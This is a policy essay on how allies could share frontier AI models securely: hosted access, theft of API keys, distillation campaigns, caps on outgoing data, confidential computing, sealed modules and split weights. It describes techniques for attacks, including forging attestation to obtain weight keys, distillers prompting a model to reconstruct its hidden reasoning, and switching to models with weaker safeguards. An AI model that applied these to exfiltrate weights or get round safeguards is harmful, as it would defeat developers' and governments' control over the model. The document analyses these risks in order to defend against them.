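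Structured access combines two kinds of control. Use controls limit who can use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping those limits by altering the model or building another like it. In Shevlane's early example, GPT-3, OpenAI treated some uses, such as picking keywords out of a passage, as generally safe. It banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case. An agreement with an ally could sort uses the same way, allowing everyone to use the model for translation but only a cyber defence agency to search for software flaws with it.

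Hosted access can also provide some of what a copy would. A partner could fine-tune the model on the provider's machines, and its safety institute could study the inside of the model by sending the developer an analysis program to run and getting back the results. The institute could then look for hidden behaviour without holding the weights, though it would have to trust the developer to run the program on the right model.

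Shevlane accepts that structured access concentrates power in the developer. Governments could set the rules for access, or an independent body could host models from many developers and decide who may use them. An alliance could give its members seats on such a body. But the body would then be another holder of model weights, and would keep several developers' weights in one place.

### Stolen accounts

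A hacker who breaks into the ministry can steal its API key and send requests in its name. This already happens to companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money. They stole AI API keys in several break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. They got the keys from the victims' software suppliers, so a ministry with good security could still lose a key through a contractor.

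Three weeks is a long time for a spy to have access to a restricted model, but once the provider cancels the stolen key, the spy keeps only the answers already collected. Someone who stole the weights could keep using the model indefinitely. The provider can also make a stolen key less useful by accepting it only from the ministry's network, replacing it every day and requiring each analyst to log in with a physical device.

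A stolen account may harm the partner more than the developer. If the service stores past conversations, an intruder can read them, along with any documents the analysts uploaded, and cancelling the key would not get them back.

### Distillation

An intruder or a dishonest customer can also distil the model, using it as a "teacher" to train a rival "student" model. Companies commonly and legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models.

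Even a small set of a model's answers can be useful for training another model. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used those to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Reuters reported the case in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

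Answers that show the teacher's reasoning are the most valuable, because the student can learn the method as well as the solution. Providers therefore hide or summarise the reasoning, and distillers try to recover it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which supplies the scores needed to train a student by trial and error.

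#### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that a White House memo had then accused China of industrial-scale campaigns. In September, Anthropic attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so the table adds a daily average.

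| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

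Anthropic's estimate for Alibaba rose quickly. In a 10 June letter to two senators, Anthropic had reported 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Either the campaign grew sharply after that, or Anthropic had at first missed much of the traffic.

The individual accounts used in a campaign may not look unusual. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of fewer than 860 per account, which an ordinary company's software could easily send. Anthropic finds such campaigns by looking for near-identical requests, shared payment methods and matching timing across many accounts. When it banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic soon moved to another group.

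On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint warning about Chinese distillation of American frontier models (NSA, *News & Highlights*, 2026). It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies said Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. They also described a grey market of resellers, known as transfer stations, that hide where requests come from. On the Chinese state's role, they said only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness".

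China's commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check its account records. But the agencies named five of the seven companies Anthropic accused and described similar methods used against several American developers. The campaigns are therefore hard to dismiss as one company's complaint, although the agencies may have relied partly on the developers' own data.

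#### How much a distiller gains

The number of exchanges does not measure how much the student model learned. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Reuters concluded that distillation can preserve selected skills but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

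Training on another model's answers also does not replace chips. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Such a loss would matter less to a company that could get most of a model's ability from the answers of another company's model.

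Moonshot's Kimi K3 gives a rough idea of the limits of distillation. The American agencies said that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train K3 and an earlier model, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Yet in the British and American government tests, K3 never took full control of a target, unlike the best closed models. Someone who stole the weights of one of those models would have had that ability immediately.

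Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking skills even if the answers it was trained on contain little about either subject, because better general reasoning improves those skills too. The original model's safeguards do not carry over to the distilled model.

#### Does a weak ally make distillation easier?

If anyone can buy access to a model, an ally with weak security adds little to the risk, because a distiller with thousands of false accounts doesn't need a ministry's account. An ally's accounts matter more if access is restricted. By September, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. If allied officials join that group, their accounts become one of the few ways to reach the model, and a distiller has good reason to look for the least protected account.

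Restricting Mythos 5 protected only some of its abilities, because the public could use the same underlying model in Fable 5. Fable's stronger filters did protect particular skills. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking ability but gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. Its staff then switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model, because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. The weakness they sought was in American developers' own products, and no ally was involved.

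Allies could help stop distillation. Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of them apparently in Singapore and Japan. Authorities there are better placed than an American company to check whether a customer's business exists. The joint warning called for sharing information with allied nations as well as with industry.

Providers are also making it harder to train other models on their answers. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and Anthropic can require suspicious accounts to prove their identity. According to EconoTimes, the company reported in October that its safeguards had cut distillers' data by 90 to 99 per cent in early results. A cut of that size would have reduced Alibaba's 151 million exchanges to between 1.5 million and 15 million, still far more than the Shanghai researchers used.

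These defences can harm honest customers. Anthropic reported that its filters may block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases, so a ministry that sends 100,000 requests a day could have up to 100 of them refused, though it would at least know. The American agencies also suggested that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. If a provider mistakenly suspected an allied ministry, the ministry's analysts could act on worse answers with no way of knowing they had been altered. An agreement on hosted access should forbid this for government accounts and require the provider to refuse openly or telephone the ministry.

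### Approved users with bad intentions

An official with a valid account can ask the model for help with something harmful, or collect its answers for a foreign intelligence service. The provider's filters examine requests, but a defender and an attacker can send the same one.

Anthropic concluded that filters cannot reliably identify intent in fields like biology, where the same research can lead to medicines or weapons. It reached this conclusion after two researchers in regions it does not serve used Claude to work on toxins that could become either. The filters let most of the work through because they are designed to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, and this research was on new compounds. Anthropic wants to offer its most capable biological tools only to trusted users, with enough record-keeping to detect misuse.

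Governments may not accept the record-keeping. An intelligence agency will want a guarantee that the provider does not store its questions, but that guarantee makes misuse harder to find. In another of Anthropic's cases, a platform gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported regions access to Claude, partly through a service that kept no data. Anthropic banned the accounts it found in May 2026. The operator returned within days, and the scientists continued to reach Claude through Anthropic partners with no-retention arrangements.

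A ministry could keep the full logs itself and send the provider only the number of requests and any warnings from the filters. This would protect the ministry's secrets, but a spy in Herman Simm's position might then be in charge of the evidence. It would be safer to encrypt the logs so that reading them required two keys, one from the ministry and one from the provider.

The ministry should also give each official a separate account. If 500 people share one key, neither the ministry nor the developer can tell whose questions have changed, and closing the account cuts off all of them. Separate accounts also limit how much one spy can collect. At a quota of 50,000 tokens a day, an official would need 200 days to collect 5,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total.

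### Limiting what can leave the data centre

Hosted inference protects the weights from a thief at the partner, but not from one inside the developer's network, who might try to send them out disguised as ordinary answers. A physical limit on outgoing data would slow this theft while still letting real answers through, because weights are much larger than answers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a similar limit for a different purpose, which is to keep chips from joining a large training run elsewhere. It describes a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but an outside connection only fast enough for the text of answers.

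Suppose a model has one trillion weights of one byte each, or one terabyte in total. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so a small government service that sends 100,000 tokens a second needs a connection of 400,000 bytes a second. Sending the weights through that connection would take about 29 days. A mass-market service that sends 10 million tokens a second needs a connection 100 times as fast, which could carry the weights in about 7 hours.

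| Service | Limit on output | Time to send 1 TB using the whole connection | Time using 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small government service | 100,000 tokens a second | 29 days | 8 years |
| Mass-market service | 10 million tokens a second | 7 hours | 29 days |

A thief who used the whole connection would block real answers, and users would complain within minutes. The last column, where the thief uses 1 per cent of the connection, is therefore closer to a theft that might go unnoticed. At that rate, a thief could copy the complete file from the mass-market service in a month, but copying it from the small service would take so long that the model would be obsolete before the thief finished.

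These times are approximate. Weights stored at two bytes each would take twice as long to send. A thief could halve the time by rounding each weight to half a byte before sending it, but this would make the model somewhat worse. The limit must also apply to every way out of the building, including maintenance connections and portable drives.

RAND's suggested SL4 cap is much stricter. At 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year, it would allow this model 50 gigabytes, or 12.5 billion tokens, an average of about 400 tokens a second. That would give 2,500 officials 20,000 tokens each (roughly 15,000 English words) on 250 working days a year, but eight AI agents writing 50 tokens a second around the clock would each take an eighth of it and leave nothing for anyone else. A ministry could stay within the cap if it wanted answers for its staff, but probably not if it wanted hundreds of agents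 repairing its software.

A tight cap on the ministry's service also doesn't protect copies of the same weights on the developer's other machines. If the developer sells the model to the public, a thief can attack that larger service instead. The cap is most valuable for a restricted model that runs only on reserved machines. For a public model, its main benefit is that serving the ally adds almost nothing to the developer's existing risk of theft.

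A cap also does not stop distillation, because the distiller wants the answers themselves. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the small service could have supplied them all in about 17 days. Protecting against distillation requires quotas, identity checks and hidden reasoning.

### Which of a weak partner's failures still matter?

The table compares what happens if a partner makes the same mistake with its own copy and with a hosted service.

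| Failure at the partner | With its own copy | With hosted inference |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers break into its servers | They can take the weights | They can take questions, answers and keys |
| A member of staff spies for a rival | The rival can get the whole model | The rival gets answers, up to the quota |
| It lets a contractor in without approval | The contractor may become another holder | The contractor has an account that the provider can close |
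| It notices a breach months late | The thief keeps the model | The thief keeps the answers but loses access |
| It removes the safeguards | Nobody outside can prevent it | It would have to find a way around the filters |

If a partner uses a hosted model, a breach there causes limited harm instead of the permanent loss of the weights. In the earlier example of five holders, the partner with a 20 per cent yearly chance of a breach raised the group's risk of losing the weights from 11.5 to 29.2 per cent. If that partner uses a hosted service instead, the risk of losing the weights stays at 11.5 per cent, and there is a 20 per cent chance that someone steals the partner's account. Hosting is safer unless a stolen account does at least 88 per cent as much damage as stolen weights.

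Accounts are easier to steal than weights, so 20 per cent may be too low. Even if the partner lost an account every year, hosting would be safer as long as each loss did less than about 18 per cent of the damage of a weights theft. A few weeks of limited access should normally do far less damage than that. The exception would be if an intruder used a restricted hacking model to break into networks and remained in them after the account was closed.

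The partner also has less to protect than if it held a copy of the model, which might require SL4 to keep safe. It still needs secure computers, careful vetting and good control of its accounts, but the provider can enforce some of this remotely. For example, the provider could refuse to connect anyone without a physical security device, so a hacker who guessed a password as weak as the Australian F-35 contractor's still couldn't get in with it alone.

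Hosting does, however, make the provider the weak point for the allies' own secrets. Every partner sends its questions to one company, and a breach there could expose them all, including those from ministries with excellent security. The developer's defences therefore matter even more to allies that hold no weights.

Users may not know which company receives their questions. Anthropic, an American company, found that the Chinese service DeepSeek had silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude. One set of forwarded requests came from an IT worker handling data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry, and it contained working login details for a Russian government database. An ally that buys access through a reseller runs the same risk, so it should contract directly with the developer and forbid any forwarding of its requests.

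## Can an ally house the weights without being able to copy them?

On a disconnected network, where hosted inference is impossible, sealed hardware could let an ally run a model without being able to copy it. Current versions rely on confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in a server's memory while the server works on it. Ordinary encryption protects a file only while it is on a disk or crossing a network. A program has to decrypt the file to use it, and whoever controls the computer can then read it.

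### From encrypted file to running model

Suppose a developer sends a model to an allied defence ministry. The ministry's server has an Intel or AMD main processor and Nvidia GPUs, which do most of the calculation. The weights reach the GPUs in six steps, and each step depends on somebody's honesty or competence.

| Step | What happens | Who has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file, which is useless without the key | The developer, to guard the key |
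| Start-up | The server starts a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts | The processor's maker |
| Attestation | The processor and the GPUs sign reports on their settings and the software that has loaded | Both chipmakers, whose keys lie behind the signatures |
| Checking | The developer compares the reports with a list of approved chips and software | Whoever approved the software |
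| Key release | The developer sends the key in a form that only this virtual machine can read | The designers of the connection |
| Use | The virtual machine decrypts the weights, and only answers come out | The chipmakers and the software's authors |

The attestation report contains a digest, a short string calculated from the software. If anyone changes the software, the digest changes. In *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected work on groups of servers, the digest covers everything from the firmware to the application. The GPU's evidence goes into the same report, but the whole arrangement depends on trusting the processor. The links between the chips also need protection. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's system encrypts traffic between the processor and GPU and between GPUs, and the GPU releases its session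 keys only after the reports pass the check.

The design is meant to keep the ministry's administrators out of the last column, and the chipmakers appear there instead. The administrators can switch the server off and they run everything around the virtual machine, but in theory they can't see inside it. The approved software matters just as much, since a program with a fault that let it write out its memory would release the weights even from a genuine chip.

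#### How long should the key last?

A server on a disconnected network cannot get a key from the developer over the network. A courier could carry the report out and the key back, or the developer could install a small key server in the building. Either way, the two sides must agree on how long the key stays valid.

If the server needs a new key after every restart, the developer can withdraw the model by refusing to issue one, but a power cut during a war could leave the ally without a model. A permanent key lets the ally run the model independently, which is why it wanted a copy, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

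An expiring key is a compromise. If the developer issued a new 30-day key every week, the ally would always have at least 23 days of access left, enough to outlast the 18-day withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026. A longer dispute would still cut the ally off. The server would also need a clock that the host could not set back.

#### Hiding the questions from the developer

The same method can keep the ally's questions from the developer. The ministry checks the attestation report itself, then encrypts each question so that only the protected virtual machine can read it. If the approved software passes nothing on, the developer's staff never see the text. This protection matters most for a hosted service, because the developer has no link to a disconnected server in the ministry's own building.

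It could also ease the dispute over logs. Misuse filters could run inside the virtual machine and tell the developer only how many requests they blocked. But both governments would want to know exactly what the software does. Scher and Thiergart describe such machines running only code that both sides have approved. A developer may resist this review, because code that runs a model can reveal its architecture and some of the methods behind it.

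Sealing the weights has a drawback for the ally too, because its experts could not search them for hidden behaviour unless the approved software included tools for doing so.

Cloud companies are already building such services. Gekker and colleagues list joint work by Microsoft and OpenAI, and by Amazon and Anthropic. They say a developer could also run a closed model on a customer's premises, using the customer's servers, and still control the weights. They also warn of a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. One unsolved problem is how to investigate a break-in when nobody may look inside the protected machine.

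### What researchers have broken

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly defeated the Intel and AMD protections that all this depends on. SecurityWeek reported on Battering RAM, a physical attack on servers with an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describe attacks that broke the protection on servers with current memory. *Mior* (2026) and *SKYFALL* describe attacks that use only software.

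| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Cost of equipment | What it defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Physical access to fit a device | $50 | Intel and AMD protection on older memory |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation, and secret keys inside AMD-protected machines |
| DDRop | One brief visit and control of the server's software | $159 in parts | Intel attestation and private memory; also affects AMD |
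| Mior | Control of the server's software | None | AMD attestation and private memory |
| SKYFALL | Control of the server's software | None | Private data in AMD-protected machines |

The low prices are among the most important findings. Chuang and colleagues built their set-up from second-hand equipment, using tweezers and simple soldering irons, and report that earlier research had put the cost of a comparable one at about $170,000. According to an account quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attack takes three minutes. The DDRop team's $159 figure excludes research and assembly labour, but the team has published its designs and code, so anyone who follows them avoids most of the research.

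DDRop was also the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date system with Intel's newer protection, while earlier attacks only read data, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The researchers could read another virtual machine's memory only in Intel's default mode. A stricter optional mode prevents that, but an attacker can still forge the attestation of a machine they control.

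#### Why forged attestation matters most

An attacker who can read a protected machine's memory gets whatever is in it. Forging attestation lets an attacker trick the developer into sending the key to an unprotected machine. The whole method depends on the developer being able to tell remotely whether a machine is protected, and a forged report makes that impossible.

Chuang and colleagues took a signing key from one genuine Intel processor and could then produce valid reports for any machine. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting a report from a different computer as their own, and then ran work on an unprotected GPU. A thief could therefore use any processor of a type the developer accepts, including one bought for the purpose, without touching the server the developer had delivered.

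The researchers bypassed the Nvidia GPU's defences, so their results don't show that anyone can read weights out of a protected GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of those defences, excludes attackers who open the chip's package to probe the memory inside, so it doesn't show how long a GPU would resist them in a well-equipped state laboratory. But a host that can obtain the key by forgery doesn't need to open the chip.

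Attestation can also fail without any tampering with chips. An attestation report shows what software a machine is running but not where the machine is. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that when attestation is combined with an encrypted connection in the usual way, an attacker can divert the connection to a second machine after the first has passed the check. The team tried seven methods of tying attestation to the connection and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The flaw affected real products, including a system that Meta built for WhatsApp.

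#### How the makers replied

Intel and AMD do not dispute the physical attacks, but say their products were never meant to stop them. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan to provide mitigations, as it had said of an earlier physical attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it cannot update the memory encryption of its current processors. The researchers therefore expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

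Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat these protections are supposed to counter. The makers have a reasonable case for ordinary cloud customers, because a large cloud company guards its buildings, has a reputation to lose and gains little from stealing from a customer. The encryption is then an extra defence against a hacker or a dishonest employee. In an allied ministry, however, the organisation that guards the building is the one the sealed hardware is supposed to keep out. On the makers' own account, then, their current processors are unsuitable as the only barrier between a host government and the weights.

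The software attacks are less discouraging in the long run. AMD assigned SKYFALL an official vulnerability number, so it treats that flaw as a fault in its product. Makers can often fix such faults with an update or a new chip. But a disconnected server receives updates late, and between the discovery of a flaw and the update, the host's administrators, who control the server's software, would have all the access they needed to exploit it.

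### What possession and time allow

In most published attacks, the attacker is a technician or spy who has a few minutes alone with the server. A host government has it for years. It can buy identical servers on the open market and destroy as many as it likes in practice before it touches the sealed one. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts would give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. The government can also compel others to help. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access forced by governments or law enforcement among the ways an attacker might reach a server, along with tampering during delivery.

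An ally has good reasons not to try to copy the weights. It can already use the model, and it would lose access to the next one if the developer found out. These reasons weaken if relations deteriorate. Once the originating state stops renewing the key, the ally has no further access to lose and the strongest motive to break the seal. A developer should therefore assume that the most determined attempt to break the seal will come when it withdraws the model.

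A rival's agent inside the ministry is a more immediate danger than a decision by the host government to copy the weights. Khan had about three years around Urenco's centrifuge designs, and a technician with that much time near a sealed server would need only one unobserved visit. Even a loyal ministry might never learn of the attack, because DDRop can leave the server running normally with its attestation unchanged.

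Sealed hardware is still safer than an ordinary copy. It stops an official from putting the file on a portable drive, and it hinders a hacker who breaks into the ministry's network from abroad but can't reach the machine. If three-quarters of the risk at the partner with a 20 per cent yearly chance of a breach comes from thieves whom the seal would stop, sealed hardware cuts that partner's chance of losing the weights to 5 per cent and the combined risk for the five holders from 29.2 to 15.9 per cent. The benefit would be much smaller if most of the risk came from insiders with access to the server room.

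#### Guards, lists and enclosures

A developer that cannot rely on the chip can monitor the room where it is kept. Scher and Thiergart, writing about how rival states might check each other's AI work, argue that physical access, such as visits by inspectors, can often replace technology that isn't ready. They suggest counting the chips in a data centre and installing cameras to make sure none leaves. For a sealed server, the originating state could also post its own guards or require one of its technicians to be present whenever anyone opens the cabinet. The ally would have to accept foreign staff in a secure building, which not every government will do.

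Some organisations that use confidential computing have responded to TEE.fail by checking where a processor is, or by accepting only specific processors they know are in safe places. A developer could release keys only to the chips it had delivered. This would stop a thief who forged an attestation report with a processor bought elsewhere, but not the host, which has the approved chips in its own building.

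Location checks have the same limit. They estimate where a chip is from how quickly it responds to signals from servers in known places. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracts the chip's private key can fake the result, and a server with no outside connection could not respond to the signals.

The remaining option is an enclosure, described by Scher and Thiergart, that destroys the chip if it detects an intrusion. A host would have less reason to attempt theft, because practice on ordinary servers would teach it less and a failed attempt on the sealed one would end its access to the model. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version of the wider mechanism in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

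Chipmakers have started to take physical attacks more seriously in some products. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is building protection into the back of the silicon. However, that work seems to concern reprogrammable chips, not the processors in AI servers.

### Secure weight modules

The experts consulted for the AI security agenda of July 2026 ranked confidential computing fourth in importance. A device designed from the start to guard weights, which Gekker and colleagues call a secure weight module, ranked eighth. The module would store the weights and do all the calculations inside one tamper-resistant case, and its only outside connection would accept questions and return answers.

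A server that uses confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and a fault in any one of them can expose the weights. The module would be safer because it would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions that an attacker could use to copy the weights. Its memory would have one area for the weights and another for questions and answers, and the fixed paths between them could not carry weights out. A separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything other than answer questions. Because the device would be much simpler than an ordinary GPU, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that its most important protections work.

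Banks and governments already guard encryption keys in sealed devices called hardware security modules, which contain fairly simple circuits. A module for model weights would have to enclose the equivalent of a whole GPU and cool it without slowing it much. Gekker and colleagues suggest keeping the loss of speed below 10 per cent.

Nobody has built such a module yet. Leading firms estimated that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take between 18 months and four years to develop, which would mean between early 2028 and mid-2030 if counted from the agenda's publication. The complete module depends on that work and several other projects succeeding, and Gekker and colleagues estimate that it is several years from production. Existing standards for tamper resistance don't help much because they weren't written with state attackers explicitly in mind.

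AI develops faster than special-purpose hardware. The proposed chip would carry out only the operations needed by transformers, the type of model in general use today. If developers changed the design of their models before the module was ready, it might be unable to run the newest one. An ally could then have secure hardware only for older models that no longer needed protection.

The model's answers could also help an ally copy it. Decades of research have shown which operations a hardware security module can perform without revealing anything about the key inside, but no comparable work exists for AI models. Even the strongest casing does not prevent distillation, which means training another model on the answers. Gekker and colleagues propose that the module return only a few likely words instead of the full list of probabilities, withhold the model's reasoning, add a little random noise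 and watch for suspicious patterns of questions. On a disconnected network, the developer would not see the warnings until someone carried them out of the building, so the module itself would have to slow down or stop answering.

Somebody must also control the module's keys. The chipmaker usually does in today's systems, but an ally and a developer might both want a different arrangement. If the originating state alone held the keys, it could shut down every module by declining to renew them. A joint body could hold the keys for an alliance, though its members would have to agree in advance on what justified a refusal to renew.

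### Splitting the model between states

An alliance could also split the weights so that no single site had anything worth stealing. A language model's layers run in order, so three states could each hold a third of them. The first site would run its layers and send the results to the second, which would do the same and send its results to the third. The sites would repeat this process for every token of the answer.

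Suppose the three have yearly breach chances of 20, 5 and 5 per cent, and that the breaches are independent. If each held a complete copy, the chance of at least one theft would be 27.8 per cent. If each held a third, a thief would have to breach all three, and the chance of that would be 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.05 per cent.

This reverses the weakest-link problem, because the chance of losing the whole model can't be higher than the chance of a breach at the best-protected site. Even if the weak state were certain to lose its part, the chance of losing the whole model would be only 0.25 per cent.

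The risk could be much higher than 0.05 per cent, though. If all three sites used the same equipment, and there were a 3 per cent chance of a flaw that exposed them all, the risk would rise to about 3.05 per cent, or 60 times as high. A thief could also collect the parts over several years. Over two years, the chance of losing all three is 0.34 per cent, nearly seven times the one-year figure. Replacing the model often, with new parts each time, would limit this second risk.

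A thief with two of the parts might also train a substitute for the third. That would take skill and computing power, but probably less than building a frontier model from scratch. The developer also has a complete copy, which splitting the allies' copies does not protect. If the developer faces a 10 per cent chance of a breach, the split copies raise the total risk only from 10 to 10.045 per cent.

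#### What splitting costs

Distance makes the model slower. A signal in an optical cable takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres. If the three sites were that far apart, each token would spend at least 15 milliseconds in transit, which would add at least 15 seconds to a 1,000-token answer. A person could put up with that delay, but an AI agent that wrote a million tokens one after another would lose more than four hours.

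The links must also carry far more data than text would require. A model that passes on 16,000 two-byte numbers for each token sends 32 kilobytes, about 8,000 times the size of the token. Tight limits on outgoing data would therefore protect a split model less well than a hosted one. The governments would also need to agree on who could see the questions, since the site with the first layers receives them as text.

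The service works only when all three sites are working. If each were available 99 per cent of the time, and their failures were unrelated, the service would be available 97 per cent of the time and down for about 11 days a year. The political risk is worse, because any one of the three governments could stop the service for the others. An ally that feared a repeat of June 2026 would now depend on two foreign governments instead of one.

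Overlapping parts would reduce that power. Suppose the first state holds parts A and B, the second B and C, and the third C and A. Any two could then run the model without the third. But a thief would need to break into only two sites, and the chance of that is 2.15 per cent. That is 43 times the risk of the strict split, though still less than half the 5 per cent risk at either of the stronger sites. The originating state could no longer switch the model off alone. Its allies would like that, but it is the main reason the originating state might refuse the plan.

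A simpler scheme splits the encryption key instead of the model. Each state holds a share of the key, and a sealed server can start only when all the states, or an agreed number of them, contribute their shares. This gives the group joint control over when the model runs and protects the encrypted file in storage. It does not protect a running server, where the complete weights are in one place and the host has the same opportunities to copy them as before.

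Neither scheme suits every military use. A model split across three countries stops working if an enemy cuts the cables between them. Forces that may lose their outside connections need the complete model on site, where its security depends on the machine and its guards.

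## Who should get which level of access?

An alliance can use different forms of sharing for different partners. It could give most officials hosted inference, give a few specialists a restricted model, and give a sealed machine to a headquarters that must work offline. It could make these choices through tiered clearance, which gives states, institutions and people different levels of access according to vetting and need.

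Setting access levels involves four decisions: which state, which institution and which people get access, and which of the model's abilities they can use. Policies often settle only some of these. The Diffusion Rule relied mainly on country groups, and the June 2026 order to Anthropic relied only on people's nationality.

### One request, four decisions

Suppose an allied country's cyber defence agency asks for a hosted model with fewer safeguards. The agency needs exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) to prove that a flaw is real, but the public version refuses to write them. The table gives one possible set of answers for an imaginary agency with 600 staff.

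| Decision | What the reviewers ask | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| State | Does it punish leaks, report intrusions and keep its promises about use? | Yes, for hosted access but not for a copy of the weights |
| Institution | Does its work need this ability, and is its network secure? | The agency qualifies, but the police force in the same building does not |
| People | Who needs the ability, and who has vetted them? | 40 analysts, each with an account that expires after a year |
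| Abilities | What is the least that the work requires? | All 40 can search for flaws, but only five can have the model write exploits |

The later decisions can reduce the risk more than the first. Suppose each account has a 1 in 200 chance each year of being stolen or misused. If all 600 staff could use the unrestricted model, the chance of at least one incident in a year would be 95 per cent. It would be 18 per cent with 40 accounts and 2.5 per cent with five. Even if a less secure ally's accounts were five times as likely to be stolen or misused, the chance with five of them would be 12 per cent.

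These figures treat each account as a separate target. An intruder who controlled the agency's network could use several accounts at once, so the agency's own security still matters.

The last decision is the hardest to enforce, because attackers and defenders can ask for the same exploit. The provider could allow exploits only for systems that the agency has registered as ones it defends, which would work for software that only the agency uses. But an exploit for a common web browser works against anyone who has not installed the fix. The agreement with the state should therefore say whether the agency must report such flaws to the software's maker or may pass them to the country's intelligence services.

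### Who runs the existing schemes?

Developers were using tiered access long before governments took an interest in it. RUSI traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages and shared it with selected partners, partly because it feared that later models could produce disinformation.

Most current access schemes are for cybersecurity. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations a Mythos model for cyber defence. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber serves security researchers and companies, and its Daybreak programme has a partner list much like Glasswing's. The developers set up these schemes on their own terms. According to RUSI, some security researchers do not understand what access they have or how freely they may test the model.

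The American government's trusted-partner list comes from the executive order of June 2026. Developers and the government choose its members together, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the order as a voluntary partnership between the government, developers and operators of critical infrastructure to find and fix software flaws. The list was therefore designed more for American power companies and banks than for allied ministries.

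By July the government was reportedly choosing the developers' partners too. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relays a CNBC report that Glasswing and Daybreak partners needed official approval through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary, and CNBC relied on two unnamed sources. But Anthropic's September announcement of Mythos 5.1 supports their account, because the company wrote that it was coordinating with the government to expand access.

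It is much less clear how anyone qualifies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the trusted-partner title has no established criteria, so nobody can properly assess whether an applicant is eligible. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership of the whitelist as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

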